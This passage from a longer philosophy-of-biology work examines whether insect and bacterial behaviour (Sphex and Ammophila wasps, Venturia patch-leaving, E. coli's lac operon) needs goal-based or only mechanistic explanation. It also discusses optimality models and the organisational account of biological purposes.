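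Behaviour that has a mechanistic explanation need not be as rigid as that of Fabre's wasp. Dennett argues that every mechanism has a limit, but he doesn't specify where the limit is, so it follows only that people are imperfectly rational. He imagines a scientist who explains a person's behaviour in twenty volumes of fine print, and Dennett sees no reason to call such behaviour "merely" mechanical. A response can also be correct even though its causes made it inevitable, as when a calculator multiplies 18 by 6 and shows 108.

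In *Tropism and Equivocation*, Strander sets out the argument Dennett attributes to MacIntyre: mechanistic systems are tropistic, tropistic systems fail to respond to some relevant considerations, systems that fail in this way aren't rational, and we can't explain what isn't rational by its reasons. Dennett rejects the third step because rationality comes in degrees. Strander thinks this reply is correct but doubts that MacIntyre argued this way. On Strander's reading, MacIntyre confuses what makes behaviour count as rational with what causes it. If a good roll of two dice is one that scores over seven, the score makes a roll good, but chance can still determine the roll. Likewise, a larva in the burrow makes it appropriate for the wasp to seal the entrance, but something else may cause the wasp to seal it.

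### What happened when other people moved the prey

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote back from Dennett and other philosophers to Fabre. Wooldridge's references include a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, who tell the story in very similar words. In the same paragraph, they report that George and Elizabeth Peckham got a different result with an American wasp. Wooldridge omitted this result and Fabre's name, and many later writers took the endless repetition to be a general fact about *Sphex*. Keijzer found that biologists had repeated the experiment several times, with mixed results.

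| Experimenter | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | Forty repeats by one wasp; two or three by some wasps in another colony |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Took the prey straight in after about four repeats on two days, and seven on another |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four repeats at most |
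| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 of 31 wasps made all fifteen repeat visits; 10 took the prey in sooner |

Jane Brockmann's experiment was the most systematic. She put the prey in fifteen different places, two to eight centimetres from the entrance. The table leaves out five wasps that gave up looking for their prey and four that didn't finish for other reasons.

The visit may also be more useful than it looks. Brockmann thought the wasps reposition their prey and go back in because prey can get stuck if they pull it in backwards. Walter Teschner pointed out that some wasps turn round inside the burrow, so they have to go in before they can pull anything in head first. Nobody knows whether Fabre's wasps turned round inside. If they did, some of the visits that seemed pointless were part of getting the cricket into the hole.

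These results refute the claim that all *Sphex* wasps get stuck, but they don't show that the wasps which broke out understood what was happening. Suppose a wasp has a 4 per cent chance of skipping the visit each time it finds its prey moved. Its chance of making all fifteen visits is then 0.96¹⁵, or 54 per cent. Of the 22 wasps in Brockmann's experiment that either finished or broke out, 12 (55 per cent) made all fifteen. The same rule fits the Peckhams' wasp badly, because a wasp following it would have only about a 2 per cent chance of breaking out within eight trials on all three days. That wasp may have had a higher chance of skipping the visit, or one that rose with each repeat. Either way, its control could be closed-ended, since a closed-ended rule can involve chance.

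Dennett's general argument also still holds, since it requires only that each mechanism will fail in some situation, not that every wasp will keep repeating its inspection when its cricket is moved. But it loses a vivid example. Keijzer suggests that the story lasted partly because it suited opposite views. Fabre used it to separate instinct from mind, while Wooldridge and Dennett used it to suggest that human intelligence is mechanical too.

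### What changes after an inspection

Most digger wasps stock a burrow in one period of hunting and never come back. A few feed each larva in instalments, though within *Ammophila* only a handful of species do this, according to Rosenheim (2025). Wasps that feed in instalments are useful here because they inspect a nest and then decide how much food to bring.

Baerends and his future wife studied one of them, *A. adriaansei*, in the 1930s. The wasp first leaves a single caterpillar with its egg. After a day or more it visits without prey, and then brings one or two caterpillars. Later it makes another visit without prey, brings a final three or more caterpillars and seals the nest for good. The couple replaced natural nests with plaster ones so that they could count and change the caterpillars inside. They found that the wasp adjusted its deliveries to the size of the larva and the amount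 of food left, and that one inspection could affect its deliveries for the rest of that day and even the next. Baerends could also make this species repeat its visit up to twenty times, so an insect can be rigid about how it gets a caterpillar through the entrance and still be flexible about how many it brings.

In *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) tested when a related wasp, *Ammophila pubescens*, will accept extra food. On heaths in Dorset, they offered each of 277 wasps a paralysed caterpillar at the start or end of four stages of nesting.

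| Stage of nesting | Accepted at the start | Accepted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Digging the nest | 0 of 93 | 30 of 33 |
| Laying the egg | 7 of 12 | 29 of 30 |
| Inspecting the nest | 3 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Bringing more food | 19 of 33 | 25 of 26 |

Before an inspection, nearly all the wasps ignored the caterpillar or threw it aside. Afterwards, often less than a minute later, most of them took it. The same kind of caterpillar was in the same place both times, so the wasp must have changed. Oi and colleagues conclude that acceptance depends on what the wasp learns during the inspection.

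The table alone doesn't establish this, because wasps also switched from refusing caterpillars to accepting them when they finished digging a nest, which had no larva to inspect. Perhaps completing one step makes the wasp ready for the next, whatever it found inside. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change the nest's contents just before the inspection, as the plaster nests allowed. Baerends's results suggest that the contents affect at least how much food the wasp brings afterwards.

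The same group measured gene activity in the wasps' brains. Wasps caught during an inspection differed most from the others, with more activity in genes associated with learning and memory. But the group had only four such wasps, and the measurements don't show what the wasps remembered or how it affected their choices.

In a study published in 2025, Jeremy Field and colleagues examined memory in wild *A. pubescens* in Surrey. The University of Cambridge reports that a female can remember the locations of up to nine nests, feeds her offspring in order of age, and waits longer before feeding one that has already had more food. To test the last point, the researchers swapped caterpillars while wasps were preparing their burrows. LBC reports that wasps given larger caterpillars waited longer before bringing more food, and started other offspring in the meantime. A wasp needn't remember the caterpillar's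 size to do this, because it could find the leftovers when it next inspects the nest.

Only 1.5 per cent of the 1,293 deliveries went to other females' nests, and even these may not all have been mistakes. Field, Savill and Foster (2023), in *Brood parasites that care*, found that females sometimes replace an egg in another wasp's nest with their own, and usually then bring food there. According to the University of Exeter, the wasps made more mistakes when they had more offspring or when a death changed the feeding order.

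### Testing a rule in unfamiliar conditions

One way to test a system is to move it outside the conditions in which natural selection or learning formed its rule and see whether it still behaves appropriately. Fabre's experiments used this kind of test, and the wasp that sealed an empty burrow failed it. The same kind of test would distinguish between the two descriptions of the Weber's law module.

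The test depends on the experimenter judging correctly which behaviour is appropriate. Repeating the inspection after the cricket was moved seemed clearly inappropriate until biologists noticed that a wasp might need to enter the nest to turn round. The old response must also put the animal at a disadvantage. It did Povinelli's chimpanzees little harm, and one more inspection may not harm a wasp much either. It can also be hard to tell which conditions are unfamiliar to the animal. Teschner watched a wasp on a steep slope fail six times to grab its caterpillar before it slid away. On the seventh attempt, the wasp gripped the caterpillar by the middle, dragged it above the entrance and held it with its legs while turning round. Teschner took this to be a new solution, but caterpillars often slide down such slopes, so the wasp or its ancestors may have met the problem before.

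A clear failure shows that an animal's control has a limit and roughly where it is, while a success shows only that any limit lies further out. If a wasp passed a hundred different tests, a rule with enough special routines would pass them too, and might still fail the next one. No number of successes could therefore show that an animal, or a person, has open-ended control, which would have to work across an unlimited range of circumstances.

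Failure doesn't show that a controller lacks a goal representation, either. A satellite navigation system that stores the destination may still send a driver to a bridge that no longer exists if its map is old. Similarly, the sealed empty burrow shows that the wasp will close a nest with no egg in it, but its brain might still represent a stocked nest without that representation affecting the sealing.

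## A parasitic wasp leaving a patch, and what optimality models explain

Many wasps lay their eggs in living insects. These wasps are called parasitoids because each larva feeds on a single host and kills it. A female that has found a cluster of hosts must eventually stop searching there and look for another cluster. Biologists have a mathematical model of when she would do best to leave. For one species, they also have a causal account of what makes her leave, which shares hardly any quantities with the model.

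### The best time to leave

Suppose that hosts live in separate patches and that a wasp takes T minutes to get from one patch to the next. Let G(t) be the number of hosts she has laid eggs in after t minutes in a patch. G rises more and more slowly, because the remaining hosts become harder to find. If she stays t minutes in every patch, her long-run rate is

R(t) = G(t) / (T + t).

The best stay is the one at which the slope of R is zero, which happens when

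G′(t) = G(t) / (T + t).

The left side is her rate of gain at that moment, and the right side is her average rate, travel included. Another minute in the patch raises the average while her current rate is above it, and lowers the average once her current rate is below it. So she does best to leave when her current rate has fallen to the best long-run average she can get. Eric Charnov published this result, the marginal value theorem, in 1976.

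For example, let G(t) = 10(1 − e^(−0.1t)), which describes a patch of ten hosts where she finds about a tenth of the remaining hosts each minute. The condition becomes 10(e^(0.1t) − 1) = T + t. If travel between patches takes 10 minutes, the optimal stay is about 11.5 minutes, and if it takes 30 minutes, the optimal stay is about 17.5.

| Minutes in each patch | Hosts found per patch | Hosts per minute, 10 minutes' travel | Hosts per minute, 30 minutes' travel |
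|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.262 | 0.112 |
| 11.5 | 6.8 | 0.318 | 0.165 |
| 17.5 | 8.3 | 0.300 | 0.174 |
| 25 | 9.2 | 0.262 | 0.167 |

A wasp loses little by leaving a patch slightly earlier or later than the best time. When travel between patches takes 10 minutes, a wasp that stays six minutes too long loses only about 5 per cent of her hosts, so a rough rule could do nearly as well as a perfect one.

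If patches differ, the same cut-off rate applies to all of them. Suppose the wasp with 10 minutes' travel between patches occasionally meets a patch of 20 hosts. Her rate there falls to the cut-off of 0.318 hosts a minute after about 18 minutes. In a patch of five hosts, it reaches the cut-off after four and a half minutes. A patch of three hosts isn't worth searching, because her rate would start below the cut-off.

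Biologists can therefore check two predictions. Stays should be longer where travel takes longer, and wasps should be finding hosts at the same rate when they leave a rich patch as when they leave a poor one. *Optimal foraging by parasitoid wasps* (1978) reported encouraging agreement with a model of this kind in the wasps' final rates of finding healthy hosts and in how long they kept searching before giving up. According to *When Parasitoid Males Make Decisions*, researchers have seen insects, birds, rodents, cattle and humans adjust their stays to patch quality.

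### What keeps a wasp on a patch

The theorem doesn't describe how an animal comes to leave a patch. Waage investigated this in a wasp now called *Venturia canescens* in *Behavioural Aspects of Foraging in the Parasitoid Nemeritis canescens* (1977), and published the main results in a journal in 1979. The wasp lays her eggs in moth caterpillars that live hidden in stored grain or fallen fruit. The caterpillars leave an oily secretion in their food as they feed. When a wasp walks onto the secretion, she slows down and probes beneath her with her ovipositor, her egg-laying tube.

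When Waage removed the odour source from under a walking wasp, the wasp sped up about threefold and usually turned sharply back towards where the odour had stopped. The same turn at the edge of a patch keeps her on it. As time passes she turns back less reliably, and eventually she walks off. A wasp that steps onto a patch with a different strength of odour responds fully again, so her antennae probably haven't just stopped working.

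To vary the odour without letting the wasps meet any caterpillars, Waage left one, five or ten caterpillars in a patch for 15 hours and then removed them. The wasps then stayed for an average of 8, 13 or 32 minutes, respectively. In another experiment, each wasp laid one egg soon after arriving on a patch with the odour of five caterpillars. These wasps stayed for 23 minutes instead of 13. Laying five eggs in quick succession had no more effect than laying one.

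Waage summarised the results in a rule. The wasp has a tendency to stay, r, which is

r = aP + (I₁ + I₂ + …) − bt,

where P is the strength of the odour, t is the time since she arrived, a and b are constants, and each I is the effect of one egg. An egg has less effect if she laid another shortly before. When r falls to a threshold, she no longer turns back at the edge. Waage offered this as a convenient summary and not as a description of the wasp's neurons.

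### Whether an egg lengthens or shortens the stay

Driessen and colleagues (1995), in *A Count-Down Mechanism for Host Search in the Parasitoid Venturia canescens*, repeated the work in small patches with few hosts. They confirmed that wasps stay longer where the odour is stronger and become more likely to leave the longer they have been in a patch. But in their experiments each egg a wasp laid made her leave sooner, which they called a count-down mechanism.

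They also re-examined Waage's experiments and concluded that the results didn't clearly show that eggs lengthen the stay. One possible problem is that Waage put about thirty caterpillars under the patch until the wasp had laid her egg, while the comparison wasps had an empty dish beneath them. The caterpillars may have added fresh odour. The longer stay also included the time a wasp spends resting and grooming after she lays.

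Either rule could serve a wasp well, depending on how hosts are distributed. Suppose half the patches hold one host, half hold ten, and both kinds smell the same. If the wasp searches at the speed in the earlier example, she has a 63 per cent chance of finding a host within a minute in a rich patch and about a 10 per cent chance in a poor one. If she finds one that quickly, the probability that the patch is rich is about 87 per cent, and the expected number of hosts still to find is about 7.8, up from 5.5 before she started searching. In such a habitat, a wasp that stays longer after laying an egg will usually do better.

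Suppose every patch holds exactly five hosts. Laying the first egg then means only that four hosts are left, and in a patch with a single host it means that none are. A wasp that responded to each egg by staying longer would waste time. Driessen and colleagues point out that grain stores have patches of very different densities, which suits Waage's rule, whereas mummified fruit on the ground usually holds one caterpillar. A count-down also occurs in another parasitoid, *Anaphes listronoti*. *The effect of temperature on host patch exploitation by an egg parasitoid* reports that females became more likely to leave after laying an egg, and at most temperatures also after rejecting a host.

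Driessen and Bernstein (1999), in *Patch departure mechanisms and optimal host exploitation in an insect parasitoid*, tested whether *Venturia* uses the count-down where hosts are few and Waage's rule where they are many. They found the count-down over a wide range of densities. In their model, the wasp's chance of leaving at each moment starts lower when the odour is stronger, though further increases in odour have less and less effect, as one might expect from Weber's law. The chance then grows exponentially while she searches without laying, and jumps whenever she lays. They tested the model on a separate set of experiments. The count-down is therefore the better supported rule for this species, though most of the evidence for it comes from one group.

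### A rule without an average

A short run of each rule shows how little information the rule needs. Suppose the odour sets the tendency to stay at 13, the tendency falls by 1 a minute, and the wasp leaves when it reaches zero. Under Waage's rule, each egg adds 10, or proportionally less if the wasp laid another egg within the previous ten minutes. Under the count-down rule, each egg subtracts 4. This example leaves out the chance element in Driessen and Bernstein's model, but a rule with fixed probabilities would still be closed-ended.

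| Minute | Event | Tendency under Waage's rule | Tendency under the count-down rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | She arrives | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | She lays an egg | 9, then 19 | 9, then 5 |
| 6 | She lays another | 17, then 19 | 3, then below zero: she leaves |
| 25 | Nothing | 0: she leaves | |

A wasp that laid no eggs would leave after 13 minutes under either rule. The only inputs are the odour, the time since she arrived, and when she laid each egg. Neither rule divides the number of eggs by the time spent, adds in travel time, or compares this patch with others.

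Yet behaviour under such a rule can look as if the wasp measured her rate of success. Waage let wasps search patches that held 1, 4, 8 or 16 caterpillars. They laid eggs faster at first in the richer patches, but in their last three minutes on a patch the rates were nearly the same in all of them, except perhaps those with a single caterpillar. This is what the marginal value theorem predicts. An observer with only these averages might conclude that a wasp leaves when her rate falls to a fixed level.

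The records of individual wasps count against that conclusion. A wasp often left after a shorter gap between eggs than some she had already stayed through. If a low recent rate had been enough to make her leave, she would have left during one of those longer gaps. When Waage simulated the rule, the simulated wasps also left patches of every density at about the same final rate, although the rule contains no such rate.

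The rule and the theorem differ when travel time changes. If travel takes 30 minutes instead of 10, the best stay in the earlier example is six minutes longer, but the rule has no term for travel. A real wasp might still adjust in the right direction. Waage found that wasps spend less time on a patch if they have recently searched another with the same density of hosts. If this effect wears off, a wasp that has travelled for longer will stay for longer, again without calculating an average.

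Odour and hosts normally occur together, but experimenters can separate them. Wasps stayed for half an hour on Waage's patches that had a strong odour but no caterpillars. *Cognitive adaptation in asexual and sexual wasps living in contrasted environments* reports that a wasp doesn't try to lay when the food and its odour are removed, even if caterpillars are present. In both cases the wasp's behaviour depends on the odour rather than the opportunity to reproduce.

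### How selection can reach an optimum that nothing tracks

Natural selection could explain the wasp's success even if its rule makes no reference to the optimum. The rule's constants, such as how strongly the odour acts and how fast the tendency to stay falls, presumably vary from wasp to wasp. If the variation is heritable, wasps whose constants produce better stay lengths will have more descendants, and the typical constants will shift toward theirs.

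Nobody has watched this happen in *Venturia*, but Erez Dekel and Uri Alon watched something similar in *E. coli* (*Optimality and Evolutionary Tuning of the Expression Level of a Protein*, 2005). The bacterium needs certain proteins to use the sugar lactose, but making them slows its growth, so they are worth making only when there is enough lactose. Cells normally switch the genes for these proteins on and off. Dekel and Alon used a chemical to keep them on, so that selection would act on how much protein the cells made with the genes fully on.

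They first measured the cost. Without lactose, cells that made the normal full amount of the proteins grew about 4.5 per cent more slowly than cells that made none, and the cost rose more steeply as the amount increased. They then measured the benefit at different concentrations of lactose. If Z is the amount of protein as a multiple of the normal full amount, and L is the concentration of lactose in millimolar, the net effect on growth was roughly

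0.17·Z·L/(L + 0.4) − 0.02·Z/(1 − Z/1.8).

At 0.6 millimolar this is greatest when Z is about 1, so the normal amount is best. At 5 millimolar the best amount is about 16 per cent higher. Below about 0.05 millimolar any amount of the proteins does more harm than good, so the best amount is none.

Dekel and Alon then grew populations at different lactose concentrations, repeatedly moving a sample of each into fresh medium. Within a few hundred generations, the cells had evolved to make close to the predicted amounts of the proteins. Populations grown without lactose stopped making them.

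Ordinary growth is enough to explain this, without any cell comparing different amounts of protein or detecting which is best. Suppose that, in a population without lactose, one cell in ten thousand has a mutation that stops it making the proteins, and so grows 4.5 per cent faster. While the other cells double 300 times, the mutants double 313.5 times. The ratio of mutants to other cells therefore rises by a factor of 2^13.5, or about 11,600, and the mutants come to make up slightly more than half the population.

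The experiment shows that selection can work this way for one simple trait in steady conditions. A wasp's rule has several constants, and grain stores and orchards change from year to year, so there is less reason to expect them to be the best possible constants.

It also helps address the common criticism that optimality models ignore mechanism. The marginal value theorem compares possible lengths of stay, but a wasp inherits a way of responding to odour, time and eggs, not a length of stay, and this way of responding has to work in every patch she meets. A rule that does well over a lifetime may therefore do badly in a particular experiment, as it did on the patches with odour and no caterpillars. *When Parasitoid Males Make Decisions* cites John McNamara and Alasdair Houston for the view that behavioural ecologists should study how such mechanisms evolve in complex environments and take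 account of the animal's internal state.

Biologists can meet this criticism and keep optimality models by using them to compare rules. Driessen and Bernstein did this in simulations, and found that the count-down rule did worse than Waage's kind of rule, or one that ignored eggs, only when travel between patches took much longer than is likely in the field. This fits the marginal value theorem, since longer travel makes it worth searching each patch more thoroughly.

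### Whether optimality models describe causes

The biologist Richard Lewontin made a more radical version of this criticism in 1979, arguing that optimality models were a shortcut, to be replaced when biologists could calculate how a population's genetic make-up changes. Potochnik (2007), in *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality*, replies that such models have a permanent use because they give a particular kind of causal explanation.

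Nobody could list every cause of an evolved trait, so Potochnik argues that a good explanation includes only the causes that matter to the question and whatever else it needs to make the outcome about as probable as the full list would. Leaving out the rest lets the explanation apply to as many possible cases as it can. If the question is how an environment shaped a trait through selection, a model of the costs and benefits may meet these conditions without any genetics. Potochnik cites mathematical work by Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman showing that if selection stays constant for long enough, a population tends to reach an optimum, or a strategy that no rare alternative can displace, whatever its genetic system.

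Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, denies that these models represent causes. Rice's main example is Geoff Parker's model of dung flies, which uses the same reasoning as the marginal value theorem. Besides the mating itself, a male spends an average of 156 minutes per cycle searching for a female and guarding her after mating. Longer mating fertilises more eggs, but with diminishing returns, and it delays the search for the next female. The model gives a best mating time of 41 minutes, and Parker observed an average of 36.

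Rice points out that the curve in this model relates possible mating times to the eggs they would fertilise. It isn't a record of the flies' history, since the population needn't have passed through those times to reach the present one. Rice also doubts that the trade-off between mating and searching can be a cause, because it isn't an event. To infer that the best mating time would evolve, the explanation also assumes an infinite population whose offspring copy their parents exactly, which is false of dung flies. Rice concludes that the model gives a non-causal "equilibrium explanation", which shows where the population would settle, given the constraints, but not how it got there.

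Two of Rice's objections concern Potochnik's standards for a good explanation. The first is that a model can predict an outcome correctly without representing why it happened, so accuracy alone doesn't make it explanatory. The second is that leaving out causes doesn't always make a model more general. For example, a model that fixes the search and guarding time at exactly 156 minutes may apply to fewer possible populations than a vaguer model that includes genes.

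Both objections are fair, but Dekel and Alon's experiment avoids the first. They measured costs and benefits separately before the populations evolved, so their predictions were not simply fitted to the outcome. They also varied the lactose and found that the evolved amounts of protein varied with it, which is the usual way to show that one thing causes another. A trade-off may not be an event, but an experimenter can change the concentration of lactose or the distance between patches. In this case Potochnik seems to be right that the model represents causes, even though it omits the mutations through which they acted.

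Rice's view is more plausible where a model is highly idealised and nobody has measured or changed the quantities in it. The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, accepts that scientists can use optimality models to give causal explanations and argues only that they often use them in another way.

Târziu (2019), in *Some Concerns Regarding Explanatory Pluralism*, finds a gap in Rice's reasoning. Potochnik thinks optimality models explain because they represent causes. If Rice is right that they don't represent causes, he can't use her reason for calling them explanatory, and it doesn't follow that they explain in some other way, since they might only predict. Rice needs an independent reason, and Târziu doesn't find one in the 2012 paper.

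Târziu doesn't accept that the models explain just because biologists regard them as explanatory. Scientists don't all agree about this, and majorities of scientists have been wrong before, as they were about continental drift. *Moving Beyond Causes* offers a partial answer by arguing that a model and its assumptions about selection can show why an outcome was to be expected. But Rice accepts that this isn't enough for an explanation, and Târziu thinks the later paper doesn't solve the problem. Târziu is criticising how philosophers justify new theories of explanation, so the criticism leaves open whether, and how, optimality models explain.

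### Describing the wasp as if she had a goal

Biologists often describe the results of optimality models in terms of what an animal wants. They might say, for example, that a *Venturia* female leaves a patch because she wants to find a better one. As with the rats that kill malformed offspring, Okasha takes such a sentence to describe the behaviour's evolutionary function, not what happens inside the animal.

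Okasha argues that biologists can't avoid the risk of confusion by speaking only of functions, because a function belongs to a single trait while a goal belongs to the whole organism. To treat an organism as if it were an agent, biologists have to assume that its traits evolved because they all contribute to the same end, its reproductive success. Okasha calls this "unity of purpose".

Some organisms have traits that do not serve the organism's own reproduction. The liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Most of the ant's behaviour still serves the ant's own reproduction, but the climbing serves the fluke's. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome that destroys sperm carrying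 a Y chromosome. This helps the X chromosome spread but reduces the fly's fertility. A biologist who tried to explain these traits by asking what the ant or the fly was trying to achieve would misunderstand them.

*Venturia* seems to be an ordinary case. Probing where there is odour, turning back at the edge and leaving after a while all tend to increase how many offspring she has, so describing her as an agent groups these behaviours correctly. It doesn't follow that anything inside her represents offspring or a better patch. Unity of purpose depends on why the traits evolved, and it is compatible with Waage's rule, the count-down rule, or a brain that calculates averages.

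### Who agrees that these explanations are teleological

Potochnik, Rice and Okasha would accept Winning's view that optimality explanations are not mechanistic, since none of them treats an optimality model as a description of parts working inside an organism. Winning also holds that these explanations are teleological, and the three differ on this. Okasha comes closest to Winning because, on Okasha's account, the model lets biologists speak as if the organism had a goal, though such talk is usually a metaphor for facts about selection. Potochnik's view conflicts with Winning's because it treats the explanation as causal. Rice agrees with Winning that the explanation need not be causal, but bases it on constraints and equilibrium instead of purpose.

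Winning's label fits one use of the models better than another. "This wasp left after 11.5 minutes because that was the best time to leave" is teleological, and it resembles what laboratory X said about its module. The same model may also support "Wasps of this species leave after about 11.5 minutes because those that stayed for much more or less time had fewer offspring", but that is a claim about past causes. If someone moved the wasps to a place where patches were 30 minutes apart, only the first explanation would lead us to expect them to switch immediately to stays of about 17.5 minutes.

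## Sugar choice in bacteria, and goals assigned to the whole organism

A biologist who says that a wasp wants a better patch is attributing a goal to the whole wasp, not to her antennae or the rule that keeps her turning back. Some philosophers think that whole organisms, including bacteria, really do have goals. *E. coli*'s choice between two sugars is a good test of their accounts because biologists know which proteins control the choice and have measured the resulting rule.

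### How E. coli uses glucose before lactose

When *E. coli* has both glucose and lactose, it usually grows on the glucose until that runs out, stops growing for a while, and then grows on the lactose. It needs two proteins to use lactose. Permease carries the lactose into the cell through the membrane, and β-galactosidase splits it into glucose and galactose. The genes for these proteins sit side by side in a stretch of DNA called the *lac* operon, and the cell switches them on and off together. Dekel and Alon's measurements show that making the proteins slows growth, so a cell that made them while it still had plenty of glucose would usually waste resources.

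The *lac* repressor is a protein that binds to the DNA near the start of the operon and stops the cell from reading the genes. *Relatively slow stochastic gene-state switching in the presence of positive feedback* explains that β-galactosidase turns some of the lactose in a cell into allolactose, which loosens the repressor's hold on the DNA. The repressor also occasionally comes off by chance, so even a cell that has never been exposed to lactose contains a few molecules of permease and β-galactosidase, and the first lactose can get in.

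Even without the repressor, the cell copies the genes slowly, because the enzyme that copies them attaches poorly to this stretch of DNA. A protein called CRP helps the enzyme attach, but only when CRP carries a small molecule called cAMP. Cells that are taking up glucose make less cAMP, so CRP helps less until glucose runs short.

Glucose also keeps lactose out of the cell. The proteins that import glucose pass phosphate along a chain and attach it to the sugar. While glucose is entering, one of these proteins, IIA, is mostly without phosphate, and in that form it binds to permease and blocks it. Little lactose then gets in, little allolactose forms, and the repressor stays on the DNA even if there is plenty of lactose outside. When the glucose runs out, IIA keeps its phosphate, releases permease and stimulates the enzyme that makes cAMP. None of this requires anything in the cell to compare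 how good the two sugars are as food.

Permease also brings in the lactose that leads the cell to make more permease. This positive feedback can give the genes two stable states. Suppose a cell has 1 unit of permease when its *lac* genes are off and 100 when they are on. Suppose also that the amount of inducer (any molecule that loosens the repressor) inside the cell equals its permease multiplied by the inducer concentration outside, and that the genes are on whenever this amount is above 10. At an outside concentration of 0.5, a cell that is off has 0.5 inside and stays off, while a cell that is on has 50 inside and stays on. The outside concentration must rise above 10 to switch the first cell on, and fall below 0.1 to switch the second off. So to predict what a cell will do, we need to know how much permease it already has, just as we needed to know *m* for the animal that learned to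 press a lever.

### The measured rule for the lac genes

Biologists can measure the rule by setting the two signals and recording how strongly cells read the genes. *Diversity in lac Operon Regulation among Diverse Escherichia coli Isolates* reports such measurements on 21 natural strains and two laboratory strains. The researchers joined the *lac* promoter, where reading begins, to a gene for a fluorescent protein, so that a brighter cell meant a more active promoter. They combined each of eight concentrations of cAMP with up to ten of IPTG, a synthetic inducer. They grew the cells in glucose to keep the cells' own cAMP low, and let them double about six times so the brightness could settle.

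In *Plasticity of the cis-Regulatory Input Function of a Gene* (2006), Mayo, Setty and colleagues describe the relation in ordinary *E. coli* as intermediate between an AND gate, which needs both signals, and an OR gate, which needs only one. The last column below uses invented numbers to show one possible intermediate relation.

| Signals present | AND gate | OR gate | An intermediate relation |
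|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cAMP only | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Inducer only | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The real relation is graded, since each signal can take any value between low and high. *Transcriptional Regulation by Competing Transcription Factor Modules* classes the same system as an "ANDN" gate, but only because it treats the two proteins as the inputs instead of the molecules that bind to them. The cell transcribes the genes strongly if it has plenty of active CRP *and not* much active repressor.

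This is closed-ended control in Winning's sense, and the experiments give some reason to think that this description is true as well as convenient. IPTG binds to the repressor much as allolactose does, but the cell can't digest it. The promoter still responds to IPTG in a medium that is rich in glucose and contains no lactose.

Mayo and colleagues also measured 12 versions of the promoter with mutations in the sites where the repressor and CRP bind. A few changes to the DNA could turn the promoter into a nearly pure AND gate, an OR gate, or a switch that responded to only one signal. An OR gate would be wasteful, because a cell that had run out of glucose would make the proteins for using lactose even without lactose. Each mutated promoter followed the rule set by its binding sites, whether or not that rule would be useful.

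The relation also differed among the natural strains. The differences depended on the rest of each strain's genes, and the strains' relatedness didn't explain them. A full account of sugar choice therefore has to include more of the cell than one promoter and two proteins, but these results don't settle whether it also has to include a goal held by the cell.

### A goal in the self-maintaining organism

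Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich introduced the organisational account of biological purposes in 2014. On this account, the switch to lactose serves the cell's own goal, because a cell is a system whose activity keeps it in existence. The account rests on closure of constraints. In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) requires a constraint to stay unchanged during the process it makes possible. β-galactosidase is a constraint on the splitting of lactose because each reaction leaves the enzyme unchanged.

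A system has closure of constraints if each of its constraints depends for its existence on another, which depends, directly or through further constraints, on the first. In a cell living on lactose, β-galactosidase helps supply energy. Ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, use this energy to make more β-galactosidase and the proteins that ribosomes contain. If either stopped working, the cell would eventually lose both. The cell's goal is then to maintain the conditions on which its own existence depends, a goal that an ordinary thermostat lacks.

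Having a goal in this sense differs from converging on a state. The cell in the permease example converges on either 1 or 100 units, and a marble converges on the bottom of its bowl. Bich regards such a final state as an effect of the process, not one of its causes. A cell's survival today, however, helps cause what the cell does tomorrow. This loop needs no backward causation, because each cause comes before its effect.

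Bich now thinks closure alone is too weak a basis for purposes, partly because it may attribute them to too many systems. A thin layer of water heated from below can form a regular pattern of rolling currents, called Bénard cells. On some interpretations, the pattern constrains the water in a way that keeps the pattern going, so closure might give it a goal. Closure also leaves out most of what organisms do. A system that only rebuilds its parts has one way to stay alive, whereas *E. coli* has several and switches between them. Bich cites the biochemists Athel Cornish-Bowden and María Luz Cárdenas, who think an organism needs regulation to avoid "collapsing into a mass of unregulated reactions".

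The revised account therefore also requires regulatory control, meaning control that helps to maintain the whole system. This requirement excludes the rolling water, which has only one constraint and nothing to regulate it. Whether it excludes ecosystems is less clear. Some philosophers think ecosystems have closure, but nobody has shown that they regulate themselves in this way or that they couldn't. Bich suggests analysing purposeful activity by asking five questions, all of which can be answered for the *lac* operon.

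| Bich's question | Answer for the switch to lactose |
|---|---|
| What conditions affect the system? | Glucose has run out and lactose is present |
| What does the system do? | It makes permease and β-galactosidase |
| Which regulatory constraints cause this? | Mainly the repressor, CRP and IIA |
| How do they affect other constraints? | They let the cell read the *lac* genes, and they unblock permease |
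| How does this help to maintain the system? | Lactose supplies energy and building materials |

Fulda objects that the organisational account identifies goals with whatever a system needs to exist, although organisms often miss their goals and survive. An animal that fails to catch an insect doesn't usually die as a result. A bacterium that makes lactose proteins it can't use doesn't die from this either, but it still seems to have done something badly.

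Bich's revision partly answers this objection. An organism with several ways of maintaining itself can use a worse one and stay alive, which Bich says leaves room for mistakes and for correcting them. Making the lactose proteins in response to IPTG would be such a mistake.

Fulda's deeper objection is that a teleological explanation should imply that the organism would have done something else if its goal had required it, and a causal loop doesn't imply this. The revision doesn't fully meet this objection, because regulation adds only as much flexibility as the measured rule contains. Bich could accept that and say that we should not expect more from a naturalistic account of purposes. Organisms would then have goals, but we could not assume that they would do whatever those goals required.

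Bich's example of a control constraint is an enzyme that switches other enzymes on or off when certain signal molecules are present. This is closed-ended control, and it fits a goal-free description of the controller. Bich also writes that control constraints "evaluate alternative modes of operation" so that the system maintains itself, which seems to conflict with that description. If this meant that the repressor leaves the DNA because the cell would benefit, the response to IPTG would count against it.

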